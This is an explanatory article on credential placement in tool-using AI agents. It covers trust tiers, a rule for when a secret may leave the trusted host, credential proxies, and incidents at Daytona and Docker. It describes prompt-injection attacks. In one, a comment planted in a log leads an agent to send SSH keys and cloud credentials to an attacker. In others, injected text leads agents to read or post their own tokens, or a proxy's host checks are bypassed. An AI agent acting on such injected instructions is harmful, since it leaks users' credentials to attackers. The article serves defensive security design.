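# Where AI agents should keep credentials, and when a secret may leave the trusted host

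## Credentials and execution tiers in a tool-using agent

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command, calling a web service or clicking a button. Many of these actions require a credential, which is a value that proves the right to use an account or service. Credentials, also called secrets, include passwords, access tokens, private keys and API keys (long random strings that a service issues to programs).

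Credential placement is the choice of which parts of the agent's system hold a secret, and for how long. The choice matters because outsiders can influence some parts far more easily than others. Some parts run only code that the operator's engineers wrote and reviewed, while others run code that a model has just written or display a web page that a stranger controls. One strict policy is to let a credential into the least-trusted part only if no other part needs its value. Judging that policy requires knowing what the parts are and what each does with a secret.

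### One task and its secrets

Suppose an employee of a small manufacturer asks an agent to read an issue in the company's private GitHub repository, find the part number in it, and look up the price on a supplier's website. GitHub is a service where teams store code and discuss work in threads called issues. The supplier shows prices only to customers who have logged in.

The request first reaches the harness, the ordinary software that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The harness sends the request to the model's provider along with a list of available tools, and authenticates with an API key that the provider issued. This key is unrelated to GitHub or the supplier, but the agent needs it for every step.

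The model answers with a tool call, structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here the call is a command to fetch the issue. The harness passes it to the sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands, generated code and browser run. The command sends a web request to GitHub. According to GitHub, anyone may list the issues of a public repository, but a private one requires a token with read permission for issues. The token goes in a line of the request called the Authorization header, after the word "Bearer".

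*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Most API keys, and passwords without a second login factor, are bearer credentials in the same sense, because they work for anyone who has a copy. The receiving server checks the value and cannot tell the owner from a thief.

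GitHub's reply goes back through the harness to the model, which picks out the part number and opens the supplier's site in the sandbox's browser. The page shows a login form. Once the username and password are in the form, the page sends them to the supplier's server, which returns a session cookie, a string that the browser stores and attaches to every later request so that the user stays logged in. The cookie is a bearer credential that did not exist when the task began.

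| Step | Component that acts | Secret in use |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next action | Harness, calling the model provider | Provider's API key |
| Read the private issue | Command in the sandbox, calling GitHub | GitHub access token |
| Log in to the supplier | Supplier's page in the sandbox's browser | Username and password |
| Look up the price | The same browser, after login | Session cookie |

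The model chooses every step but never needs to know a secret's value. To read the issue, it must name a tool and a repository, but another component can supply the token.

An execution tier is a group of components that share memory, files or privileges, so a secret that one component can read is open to the others. Components drawn as separate boxes in a diagram can still share a tier. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen describe a first version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container, and therefore in one tier. Code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment to get the tokens. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic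 later moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox could not reach them.

The trusted host is the tier, run by the user or operator, that stores secrets and does not run code written by the model. Anthropic's first version had no trusted host because it stored secrets and ran the model's code in a single container.

### Hostile text and the model's context

The attack on that container relied on prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says such text can appear in code repositories, proposed code changes and the instruction files that coding agents load. Parker (2025),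 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, points out that on the web it can also appear in a user review or in a third-party frame on an otherwise legitimate page.

*Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) describes an agent that opens a log file while debugging a production fault. An attacker has planted a comment among the genuine error messages that the billing service has moved and that two diagnostic commands will check the connection. If the agent runs them, the commands send the machine's private SSH key (which opens other servers) and its Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address, so the attacker can steal both just by getting a few lines into the log.

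The GitHub issue could serve the same purpose in the purchasing task. The repository is private, but employees often paste customers' emails and error reports into private issues.

Developers train models to resist prompt injection. Anthropic says it does this with its Claude models, but it still recommends controls outside the model. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* goes further, advising developers to design agent systems as if someone will attempt injection and data theft. That assumption is the safer basis for deciding where to keep credentials, since one successful attack is enough to copy a bearer credential.

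Secrets should be kept away from the model both because it may encounter hostile instructions and because its context is widely copied. The context is the text the model works from: its standing instructions, the user's messages and the tool results so far. A harness typically sends this text again with each call to the model, and it also keeps records. In Anthropic's service, the session is an append-only log of everything that happened, and it survives a crash of the harness so that work can resume. This durability is a drawback if someone has pasted a password into the session, because the password stays in the log too.

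*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting exposure as a chain of five stages, which the GitHub token can illustrate.

1. Introduction: the employee pastes the token into the chat to save time. A prompt template, source file or tool configuration can bring a secret in just as well.
2. Propagation: the system copies the token into the conversation history, execution logs and memory stores. The model may write it into a script, and a failed request may repeat it in an error message.
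3. Trigger: an injected instruction, a malicious tool response or a plain model error leads to a request for the secret or for some harmful use of it.
4. Execution: the token authorises whatever its permissions cover, which may include deletion or publication.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the agent, the session and the company's own controls.

Kenney and colleagues propose a vault as the remedy and work at Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault, but the chain does not depend on the product. They argue that a designer can eliminate introduction and propagation by keeping reusable credentials out of the context and any state the agent can see. They add that custody alone does not address execution or persistence, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out destructive operations it is authorized to perform. That reason is good for execution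 but weaker for persistence, since replaying a token requires a copy of it, and in their own rough scoring the threat from replay falls from 20 to 8 on a 25-point scale once the vault holds the credential.

### Who can influence each tier

Ubl and Arora, writing for the cloud company Vercel, divide an agentic system into four actors and ask how much trust each deserves. The agent is the model with its context and tools, and it is open to injection and unpredictable behaviour. A company can trust the harness around the agent as it would any other backend service, because engineers build and release the harness in the ordinary way. Generated code is the actor they find hardest to reason about, because it can do anything the programming language allows. The filesystem stands for the whole surrounding environment, whether a laptop or a virtual machine. The other actors need its files, but it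 also needs protection from them. A secret does nothing by itself, but secrets are the fourth actor because the design question is which of the others can reach them.

Sorting the purchasing agent's parts by who can influence them gives roughly this order, from most to least trusted.

The first tier is the trusted host, including the harness if it runs there. The operator's engineers and the suppliers of the software they install control this tier. Hostile text also passes through the harness, but the harness forwards it as data and, barring a bug, does not act on it.

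The model is the next tier. Anyone whose words reach its context has some influence over it, including whoever wrote the issue. But the model only outputs text, and the harness can refuse a tool call.

The sandbox is even less trusted. Anyone who can steer the model can steer the code it writes, and anyone who wrote a package or script that the agent installs or runs can also directly influence what happens there. Nobody reviews this code before it runs.

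A web page in the agent's browser belongs at or near the bottom of the trust tiers. The supplier controls the page, and so does any outside company whose scripts the supplier loads. The browser runs the code they send, so they don't have to persuade a model to act. But the browser also confines the page, which ordinarily cannot read the sandbox's files. Whether the sandbox or the page is the least-trusted tier therefore depends on the secret. It is the sandbox for the GitHub token and the page for the supplier password.

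GitHub's and the supplier's servers are outside this ranking because they are not part of the agent's system, and each has to receive its own credential to check it.

### Least privilege and its three questions

Under least privilege, the usual principle for deciding who gets access to what, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason for it was to limit the damage from an accident or error, and they gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Ubl and Arora apply the same idea to agents when they write that an agent can use a database tool without seeing the database password.

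For a credential, the principle raises three separate questions: what the credential permits, how long it lasts, and where it is.

The issuing service mostly determines what a credential permits and how long it lasts. A user creating a fine-grained token on GitHub chooses which repositories it covers and what permissions it carries. The user also sets an expiry date, as GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains, although a token may last forever unless the organisation forbids it. For the purchasing task, a careful employee would create a token that can only read issues in one repository and expires after a week.

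None of this determines where the token is stored, and safe storage and narrow permissions can't substitute for each other. If the token is in the sandbox, hostile code can copy it, and the thief can read the company's issues from another computer for the rest of the week. If a broad, permanent token is on the trusted host instead, hostile code can't copy it, but any request the host makes for the sandbox carries the token's full authority.

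Anthropic's engineers considered relying on narrow permissions alone but decided against it, because the safety of a narrow token depends on an assumption about what the model cannot do with it, and models keep getting more capable. Kenney and colleagues observe that researchers have paid less attention to credential placement, meaning where a credential physically is during an authenticated call, than to injection or to leaked secrets in general.

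### The key in the environment variable

The common default is to put the secret in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any program that this one starts normally inherits a copy. This is convenient because command-line tools often read a token from there, and the same code runs unchanged on a laptop and on a server.

With the GitHub token in such an environment variable, the agent's request for the issue works at the first attempt. But the token is also available to a package's installation script, a test file from the repository, or any program the model writes after reading an issue that contains malicious instructions. Each can read it with one line of code, without exploiting a security flaw. A command that prints the environment sends the token back to the model as a tool result, and from there into the logs. OpenAI's *Sandbox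 Agents* advises developers to treat sandbox credentials as runtime configuration and keep them out of prompts. This is sound advice, but it does not prevent a command's output from exposing the token to the model.

Ubl and Arora of Vercel, which sells a sandbox, say that most agents today run generated code with full access to secrets. They give no count, but NVIDIA's security team also finds that sandboxed processes often inherit keys the task does not require. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Many skills run directly on the user's machine with the full privileges of the program that hosts them, including access to environment variables and credential files. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has access because of where it runs,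 without anyone having granted it that particular credential.

A sandbox protects what is outside it, so it does not protect a key placed inside. A secrets manager, which stores credentials in encrypted form and provides them on request, does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a stored secret is still exposed to agent-generated code once someone injects it into the environment.

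Yet the same OpenAI guidance puts one key in the sandbox on purpose. The program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service authenticates with a key in an environment variable, which generated code can read. That key can only connect environments. OpenAI tells developers to keep their main API key and all third-party credentials, which would include the GitHub token, outside the sandbox.

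## The placement rule and its terms

OpenAI's exception makes sense because only the connecting program, which runs inside the sandbox, needs that key, whereas the harness needs the main API key. The same distinction applies to any credential, which may enter the least-trusted tier only if that tier alone needs its value.

The rule sets a necessary condition, so an operator may still refuse to release a secret that meets it, such as the password to the company's bank account. The rule's strictness depends on what counts as using a secret, what counts as needing it, and what counts as being the only tier that needs it.

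### The rule in symbols

Let *s* be a secret and *t* the least-trusted tier that could hold it. Let N(*s*) be the set of tiers that must compute with the value of *s*. Then:

*t* may hold *s* only if N(*s*) = {*t*}.

N(*s*) can differ from {*t*} in three ways. It may be empty, as with a leftover key in an environment variable that no part of the task uses. It may contain only other tiers, usually the trusted host. Or it may contain both *t* and another tier, in which case *t* may not hold the secret even though it has a use for it. Here the rule is stricter than need-to-know, which would let both tiers have a copy.

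The word "must" needs a precise reading too, because several tiers can often do the same job. Take every operation that uses the value of *s*, such as writing it into a request or signing with it, and assign each one to the most trusted tier that can perform it. N(*s*) is the set of tiers that end up with at least one operation. If O(*s*) is the set of operations and m(*o*) is the most trusted tier able to perform operation *o*, then:

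N(*s*) = { m(*o*) : *o* in O(*s*) }.

Since *t* is at the bottom of the order, m(*o*) equals *t* only when no other tier can perform *o*. So N(*s*) = {*t*} means that the secret has at least one use and that only *t* can carry out any of its uses. The GitHub token fails this test because a program on the trusted host can write the token into the Authorization header, just as a command in the sandbox can. The operation therefore goes to the host, and the sandbox may not hold the token.

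### Consumers and custodians

A consumer is a tier that must use the secret's actual value to produce or check a proof of identity. It might write a token into a finished request, sign a challenge with a private key, or compare a submitted key with a stored one. The program on the host that adds the GitHub token to an outgoing request is a consumer.

A custodian only stores the value or passes it on unchanged to the tier that will use it. A password manager that keeps the supplier password and delivers it to the login page is a custodian, so it does not count in N(*s*). If custodians counted, N(*s*) would usually contain the host, because the host usually stores a credential before anything uses it, and hardly any secret could meet the condition.

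Custodians can still expose secrets, even though the rule leaves them out of the count. Kenney and colleagues recall that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets stored for its hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Custody belongs with a trusted tier. The rule never allows the least-trusted tier to have custody, because merely storing or forwarding *s* does not put a tier in N(*s*).

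Daytona, a company that hosts sandboxes, accidentally made them custodians of its customers' credentials. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), when a customer authenticated to a sandbox with the company's command-line tool or programming library, the customer's API credential was passed to a process inside the sandbox, which kept it in memory. For developers' convenience, the default sandbox image let any user take administrator rights without a password, so anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could read the credential from memory and impersonate the customer. With a typical account, that gave access to the organisation's other sandboxes and their files. A thief's calls would have looked like ordinary activity in Daytona's logs, so the company could not rule out that someone had exploited the flaw, and it told affected customers to replace their keys.

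The sandbox received and held the customer's key, but the repair is good evidence that it was not a consumer, meaning that it never had to compute with the key. A security researcher reported the problem on 9 April 2026, and within five hours Daytona had changed the proxy in front of the sandboxes to strip the Authorization header before a request reached them. The company reported no loss of function, so whatever checks the key must be outside the sandbox. A diagram of the data flows would not have revealed this, because it would have shown the sandbox as one of the key's users. Engineers can run the same test before an attack by removing a credential and seeing whether anything breaks.

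Daytona also told customers that they were not affected if their own images gave no administrator rights. That was true of this attack, which depended on those rights. But those customers' sandboxes also broke the placement rule, because they held the credential without needing it, and only an operating-system permission kept other programs from reading it.

### What it means to need the value

A program often needs only the result of using a secret, rather than the secret itself. For example, browsers will not trust a web server's encrypted connections unless the site's private key is used, but Sullivan's *Keyless SSL* points out that the handshake (the exchange of messages that opens an encrypted connection) uses that key only once. In one type of handshake, the server uses the key to decrypt a value the browser has sent, and in another, it uses the key to sign the messages exchanged so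 far.

Cloudflare, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, moved the one handshake step that uses the private key to a key server that the customer can run. Cloudflare's machines do the rest of the handshake and compute a session key for each connection, so the private key can stay with the customer. A returning visitor can resume an earlier session without another private-key operation. The key server must check who is asking, because it would otherwise perform private-key operations for anyone who could reach it.

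The supplier's login page needs the password itself, at least in today's browsers. The page's own code takes the password from the form, may check or transform it, and determines what goes to the supplier's server, and nothing on the trusted host can do this in its place.

Yet even this need results from browser makers' decisions. Chrome once gave a page a credential object that it could pass to a network function to log the user in, but the page could not read the password inside. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Wilken, May 2017) announced that pages would be able to read the password directly. Under the old arrangement, a site could not send the password as JSON or hash it first, and the protection had turned out weaker than its designers wanted. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, judged that the change did not improve security but did not significantly worsen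 it either. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) instead uses a modified browser that swaps a random stand-in for the real password, so the page would no longer be in N(*s*).

Where a sandboxed agent's credentials should be kept can depend on which agent a person runs. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a tool that keeps most secrets on the user's machine, where a credential proxy adds them to outgoing requests. A program in the sandbox can get an SSH signature from the host without being able to read the private key. For secrets that belong in the body of a request, an experimental feature gives the sandbox a placeholder to work with.

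OAuth logins, which end with a service issuing a token, are less uniform. For several agents, the login runs on the host and the token stays there. Docker cannot intercept the login for third-party agents, so logging in from inside the sandbox leaves the real token there. Docker recommends using a stored API key instead where the service supports one. An agent package's author can also turn on an option that sends the real token into the sandbox, whether or not the sandbox needs it. An answer about whether the sandbox needs a secret therefore applies only to one version of one product, and the operator has to check again after an upgrade.

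The delay from using another tier is seldom a good reason to say that the sandbox needs a secret. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker, a local program that makes web requests and runs remote commands for the agent. In their tests against local servers, it added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command. Compatibility is a more serious problem. They concede that people would have to adapt existing workflows that give the agent direct access to the user's SSH keys.

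### What it means to be the sole consumer

The supplier password meets the condition if the login page is the only part of the agent's system that uses it. The employee may also have memorized it, but neither the employee nor the supplier's server is a tier of that system.

Suppose the supplier also runs an API for stock levels that accepts the same username and password, and a program on the trusted host calls it every night. N(*s*) becomes {host, page}. The page still needs the password, but it may no longer hold it. A malicious script on the page could steal access to the API as well as the login, and the company could not cancel the stolen password without stopping the nightly job.

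The remedy is to use two credentials. WordPress, the software behind many websites, has offered this since December 2020. WordPress' *Application Passwords* explains that a user can generate a separate password for each program that calls a site's API. These passwords do not work at the login form, and the user can revoke one without changing the main password. If the program on the host uses an application password and the login page receives the main password, each secret has one consumer, and the rule allows the page to hold the main password.

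This separation protects the API better than it protects the account, because the less trusted tier receives the main password, which is more powerful than an application password. Someone who steals the main password can log in through the form and, if no second login factor is required, generate new application passwords from the user's profile page. A stolen application password doesn't work in the login form. Giving the agent its own account, with fewer rights than the employee's, would limit the damage.

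### Deciding where a secret goes

An operator can apply the rule to a secret *s* and a least-trusted tier *t* in five steps.

1. List the operations that use the value of *s*. Include sending it to a service, signing, hashing and checking, and leave out storage and delivery.
2. For each operation, find out whether a more trusted tier can perform it with the mechanisms now available. If one can, assign the operation to that tier.
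3. For each operation that only *t* can perform, look for a derived or shorter-lived value that would do instead. If there is one, keep *s* out of *t* and take the substitute through the same steps, since it is a credential too.
4. If *t* is now the only tier that needs *s*, release *s* to it, for use only at a named destination and only for as long as the operation takes.
5. If *t* and another tier both need *s*, issue a separate credential to each. If the service cannot do that, keep *s* on the host and find another way to do the work, or leave it undone.

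The GitHub token stops at step 2 because the host can make the authenticated request. The supplier password goes past step 2 because it is used only to log in, and only the page can do that. A session cookie would be a shorter-lived substitute, but the supplier issues one only after a page has submitted the password. The operator can therefore release the password at step 4, to the supplier's own web address and for the length of the login.

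Step 2 can give a wrong answer when the host has the secret but uses it in the wrong form. Kenney and colleagues had this problem with the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which requires an API key as a parameter in the URL. Their company's vault was set up to put the key in the Authorization header, so the service rejected the request. No secret leaked, but a developer in a hurry might take the failure as proof that the sandbox needs the key. The right fix is to correct the setting on the host.

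Anthropic's hosted agent service uses a substitute like the one in step 3. When the model calls an external tool, the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the token to fetch the real credential from a vault, then calls the external service. The token still needs protection, because anyone who can present it to the proxy might be able to use the tools, but it does not reveal the real credential.

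### Factotum, a precedent from 2002

The idea of using a secret on a program's behalf is much older than AI agents. *Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) describes a redesign of Plan 9, a Bell Labs operating system. At its centre is a program called factotum, which holds a user's keys and handles authentication for the user's other programs.

One of the paper's examples is a mail program that logs in to a mail server with a challenge-response protocol, in which the server sends a fresh challenge and expects an answer that only someone with the password could compute. The mail program passes the challenge to factotum. Factotum computes the answer, and the mail program sends it to the server. The mail program never has the password and does not contain the code for the protocol. Under the placement rule, factotum is the consumer and the mail program only relays messages.

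Cox and colleagues made factotum a separate process because a shared code library would run in the same memory as the program using it, so a fault or an attack in that program could reach the security code. They also had the operating system block other programs, even those belonging to the same user, from reading factotum's memory. Factotum can also run on a different machine from the programs that use it. A user can work on a shared server while factotum runs on the user's own terminal and answers the server's authentication requests, so the secrets need not leave the terminal. A trusted host that serves a remote sandbox is in much the same position as that terminal.

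The one exception is for services that accept only a plain username and password. For these, factotum gives the password to the program that asks, but only if the user has marked the key for this protocol, which Plan 9 calls "pass". Plan 9's manual page *FACTOTUM(4)* documents a small command that prints such a username and password in clear text for use in scripts. The programmers call the protocol "just a repository for a password" in a comment at the top of its source file, Plan 9's */plan9/sys/src/cmd/auth/factotum/pass.c*, and add, "We don't want to encourage this".

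Factotum is therefore a precedent for the part of the rule about need, because it releases a value only where the protocol leaves the program no other way to log in. It does not require a sole consumer. Any program running as the user can ask for a "pass" key, and several can hold the same password at once. Factotum also does not tie a released password to a destination. A key can name a server, but the manual requires only a username and a password for this protocol, and factotum cannot control where a program sends the password after receiving it.

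Cox and colleagues also saw that keeping a key inside factotum would not stop an attacker from using it, because an attacker who took over a process running as the machine's owner could ask factotum to authenticate. For sensitive keys, such as one for a bank account, they added a setting that requires the user to approve every use.

### Scopes, lifetimes and secrets the model never sees

Several other good practices, such as limiting a credential's scope, could be mistaken for the placement rule. Even a read-only GitHub token breaks the rule if it is in the sandbox, because the host could have made the request.

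A system can also follow the rule while using a credential that permits far too much. In Kenney and colleagues' rough scoring, the threat from an over-privileged credential falls only from 20 to 15 when a vault holds it. For this reason, CapSeal's broker can also restrict a request to one method, host and path, and check that the body has an approved form.

Jin and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for placement than for those limits. They used scripted prompts to try to make the agent reveal its API key. The key leaked in every trial of the two comparison systems that gave it to the agent directly, and in no trial of CapSeal. They used other prompts to try to make the agent use a credential at an unauthorized destination or for a forbidden command. None of these succeeded against any system, including the two without CapSeal's restrictions, so the experiment does not show whether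 the restrictions helped.

A misplaced credential can also be short-lived. In March 2026 NVIDIA (2026) described how OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes, handles credentials. When creating a sandbox, the user names the credentials it should have. OpenShell puts only those into environment variables and erases them when the user deletes the sandbox. This limits how many secrets the sandbox has and for how long, but while the sandbox exists, code running there can read a GitHub token supplied this way. For calls to the model, however, a router outside the sandbox discards any credential the sandbox has supplied and adds the real one. The same sandbox can therefore follow the rule for the model provider's key and break it for the GitHub token.

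Keeping a secret out of the model's context is no substitute for keeping it out of the agent's reach. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how this affected the design of the company's service for running agents on GitHub Actions, its system for automating software tasks. In an ordinary Actions job, every process on the virtual machine can read the tokens, so a prompt injection can make the agent find one and post it in a public comment. GitHub therefore put the agent in its own container, moved the token for the model provider to a separate proxy, and gave the credentials for external tools to a gateway in another container.

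The model may soon see a secret kept in the sandbox, since printed output returns to the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined about 17,000 skills and attributed 1,371 issues to careless programming, 1,007 of which came from statements that print or log information. The study counts a leak only when a credential reaches a recipient that the skill's stated purpose neither declares nor requires. A skill that openly takes a GitHub token and uses it as described would not count as a leak, but it would break the placement rule if it ran in the sandbox and the host could have made the call.

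Anthropic's handling of Git, the version-control program, is harder to classify. Its service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, and also builds the token into the sandbox's Git setup so that the agent can fetch and upload changes without handling the token. If the setup stores the token, any program in the sandbox can read it, even though the model has never seen it. If Git instead reaches the repository through a proxy outside the sandbox, the sandbox contains no token to copy. Anthropic's general aim is that generated code should never be able to reach the tokens, which would require something like the proxy, but it does not explain how the Git setup achieves this.

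## Outbound HTTP requests and the secret that stays on the host

Git can work through a proxy because it needs only GitHub's response to a request carrying the token. The same is true of the command that reads the issue in the purchasing task, so the sandbox is not a consumer of the token.

An HTTP request has a method (GET to read, POST to submit), a host, a path, a set of named headers and sometimes a body. A bearer token in the Authorization header does not depend on any of the other parts, so the trusted host can write that line after the sandbox has finished the rest. (Services that want a signature computed over the whole request are harder to serve.)

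A credential proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real secret to requests after they leave it.

### One call to api.github.com

A program normally encrypts a request to GitHub so that only GitHub can read it, which prevents a proxy from adding a line to it. The proxy therefore has to accept the program's encrypted connection itself and open another to GitHub. Suppose the operator has stored the GitHub token on the host and allowed its use only at api.github.com. The call then goes as follows.

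1. A command in the sandbox writes a GET request for the issue. It leaves out the token, or puts a worthless string in its place, because some tools refuse to start without something that looks like a key.
2. The request reaches the proxy, since the sandbox has no other way out. In the system that Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes, the agent's virtual machine has no network card at all, only a few channels to the host.
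3. The command asks for an encrypted connection to api.github.com and expects a certificate, a signed statement that the machine answering speaks for that name. The proxy makes one and signs it with its own certificate authority. The sandbox trusts this authority because the operator's software installed it there, so the command accepts the certificate, and the proxy can decrypt the request.
4. The proxy compares the destination with the hosts allowed for the token.
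5. If the destination is allowed, the proxy takes the token from the host's store, removes any Authorization header that the sandbox wrote, and writes its own.
6. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the real api.github.com. It checks GitHub's certificate against the host's own list of authorities and sends the completed request.
7. GitHub checks the token and returns the issue. The proxy searches the response for the token and passes it back over the first connection.

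| After step | In the sandbox | On the trusted host | At GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request written | Request without the token | Token in its store | Nothing yet |
| 3. Request decrypted | The same request, and the authority's public certificate | Token, readable request, and the authority's private key | Nothing yet |
| 5. Header inserted | No change | Completed request with the token | Nothing yet |
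| 6. Request sent on | No change | Completed request with the token | Completed request with the token |
| 7. Response returned | Text of the issue | Token in its store | Its own record of the request |

Ghosh recorded a session with a real token. Printing the variable inside the virtual machine showed only a placeholder, but a request to api.github.com with that placeholder returned the account's login name. The session log listed one use of the secret, by name and host, and did not contain the token's value.

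Step 3 creates a new secret, the certificate authority's private key. Anyone who has it can pose as GitHub to the sandbox. Only the proxy signs certificates, so under the placement rule the key belongs on the host. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox, with its private key kept in a process outside the sandbox. Tracekit Box also creates one authority per sandbox and restricts it to the names of hosts that may receive a secret, so a certificate it signed for any other name would be invalid.

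Interception breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site, because they reject the proxy's certificate. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts HTTPS connections only to hosts that have their own secret and leaves the rest encrypted. A placeholder can leave through those other connections, but it is useless to whoever receives it.

### Inserting, replacing and building

The simplest kind of credential proxy uses header insertion. The sandbox sends an ordinary request, and the proxy uses the destination to choose which credential to add. Docker supplies a table of services for this. The GitHub entry covers six hosts with one stored token. The proxy adds credentials only to HTTPS requests and forwards plain HTTP without them, which is sensible because anyone on the network path can read plain HTTP.

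On Cloudflare, the developer writes the rule for each host as a short JavaScript function, and the platform runs it on every request from the sandbox to that host. The function can look up a different key for each sandbox. It can also block every method except GET, which helps when a service offers no read-only tokens.

Header insertion requires no changes to programs in the sandbox, but the proxy authenticates every request to the destination host, including requests from a malicious package that would otherwise have reached GitHub unauthenticated.

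With placeholder replacement, the proxy adds a secret to a request only if a program has put a placeholder in it. The user of Tracekit Box gives the trusted host a secret, the exact hostnames that may receive it, and one header, which is Authorization by default. The sandbox gets a placeholder made of the prefix "tkbox_GH_" and 32 hexadecimal digits. A program puts the placeholder where the token would go, and the proxy replaces it with the real value. With two placeholders, a program can choose between two accounts at the same service. This adds convenience more than protection, because any other program in the sandbox can also read and use the placeholders.

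Limiting the replacement to one header matters as much as limiting it to named hosts. If the proxy replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared, hostile code could put the placeholder in a comment on a public GitHub issue. The proxy would then send the real token to GitHub, an approved host, and GitHub would publish it. Tracekit Box blocks any request it can read that has the placeholder outside the chosen header. In Ghosh's automated tests, a server received the real value in the Authorization header, and the proxy refused a second request that had the placeholder in a different header.

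Docker's experimental placeholders work in a similar way. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the secret only in headers the user names, so the feature does not work for a secret that must be sent in the request body.

Jin and colleagues restrict the sandbox further. They designed CapSeal's broker to construct requests within fixed limits, because an agent with a general proxy can still redirect requests and change what it sends. The agent first asks for a capability, which is permission to make one kind of request with one secret. The capability fixes the method, host and path, and specifies a schema, which formally describes what the body may contain. If the operator's policy allows the request, the broker returns a handle that works only in the current session, for a limited time and number of calls.

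To make a call, the agent presents the handle and the contents of the request. The broker checks the method, host and path, then the size and headers, and rejects any authorization header the agent supplied. It also checks the body against the schema. If any check fails, the broker refuses the request before using the credential. For the purchasing task, a capability could allow only GET requests to api.github.com at the path for one repository's issues. Even if the employee had stored a token with access to everything the company owns, code in the sandbox could use it only to read those issues.

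However, someone has to describe each kind of request in advance, and programs such as Git compose their own requests. The effort is reasonable for an agent that makes a handful of known calls. A coding agent runs whatever tools a project uses, so header insertion or placeholders suit it better, perhaps with a few rules about methods and paths like those Cloudflare's functions allow.

### Where the proxy may send the secret

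All these designs rely on destination binding, which allows a secret to be sent only to named hosts or web origins. Without it, hostile code that cannot read the secret could still have the proxy send it to an attacker's server. Docker closed one such gap in version 0.51.0, released on 3 November 2026, by stopping its proxy from filling in a custom secret unless the user has named a destination for it.

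A short list of exact hostnames is safest. Docker lets a user write "*.example.com", which extends trust to everyone who can run a server under that domain. Tracekit Box does not accept wildcard patterns for secrets.

The proxy also has to check the name that decides where a request goes. The destination can be named in three places: the sandbox's request for a connection, the encrypted handshake, and the request inside the connection. Tracekit Box refuses a connection if the first two names differ, but Ghosh found a form of request that got past the check on the third. It travelled inside a connection to an approved host but named another site, and the proxy forwarded it with the real secret in it. Some web servers route requests by that inner name, so the secret could have reached the other site while the log showed only the approved host.

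This was the most serious of nine faults that Ghosh found by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs). Ghosh fixed all nine. The tests so far consist of fuzzing and scripted attacks, and nobody has yet placed a capable agent in the system and told it to escape.

Redirects raise the same problem after the request has gone out. A redirect is a response that tells the client to fetch another address, possibly on another host. If the proxy follows it and forwards the Authorization header, the approved server has in effect picked a new recipient for the token. It is safer for the proxy to return the redirect to the sandbox. The program there makes a new request, which goes through the destination check and gets no token unless the new host is on the list.

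A proxy that follows redirects itself should repeat the check for each redirect and drop the credential if the check fails. It can't rely on an HTTP library for this, because many libraries drop the Authorization header when a redirect leads to another host but keep custom headers, such as the "x-auth-token" in Cloudflare's example.

Docker has an explicit rule for a case similar to a redirect. A private registry, which stores packaged software, may respond to a request by naming a different host where the client should exchange its credential for a token. Docker's proxy allows this if the address is on the registry's own host or belongs to a pair built into Docker. The user must approve any other address beforehand, and the match is exact, so an extra slash at the end makes it a different address.

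The list must be out of the sandbox's reach, and so must any program that fetches secrets for the proxy. For example, Docker's proxy can run a command on the host to get a current GitHub token. Docker tells users to keep such programs, and any code or settings they load, outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, code in the sandbox could rewrite a program that the host will run.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw, CVE-2026-136998

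In November 2026 a researcher showed that Docker's proxy took its list of destinations from the wrong place. Docker Sandboxes runs each agent from a kit, a packaged configuration that may come from a third party. The kit lists the services it needs credentials for and the hosts that should receive those credentials. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, users have had to approve a third-party kit's request, and the software saves the approved service and hosts in a file.

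Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered that the proxy never checked the saved hosts. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, which Kennedy published on 30 November, explains that a kit could be approved once and, after a later update, send the developer's real key to an attacker. The security news site The Hacker News reports in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) that the proxy checked only that the user had approved the service, then took the destinations from the current version of the kit. A changed kit could therefore name a host that the user had never seen without triggering a new prompt.

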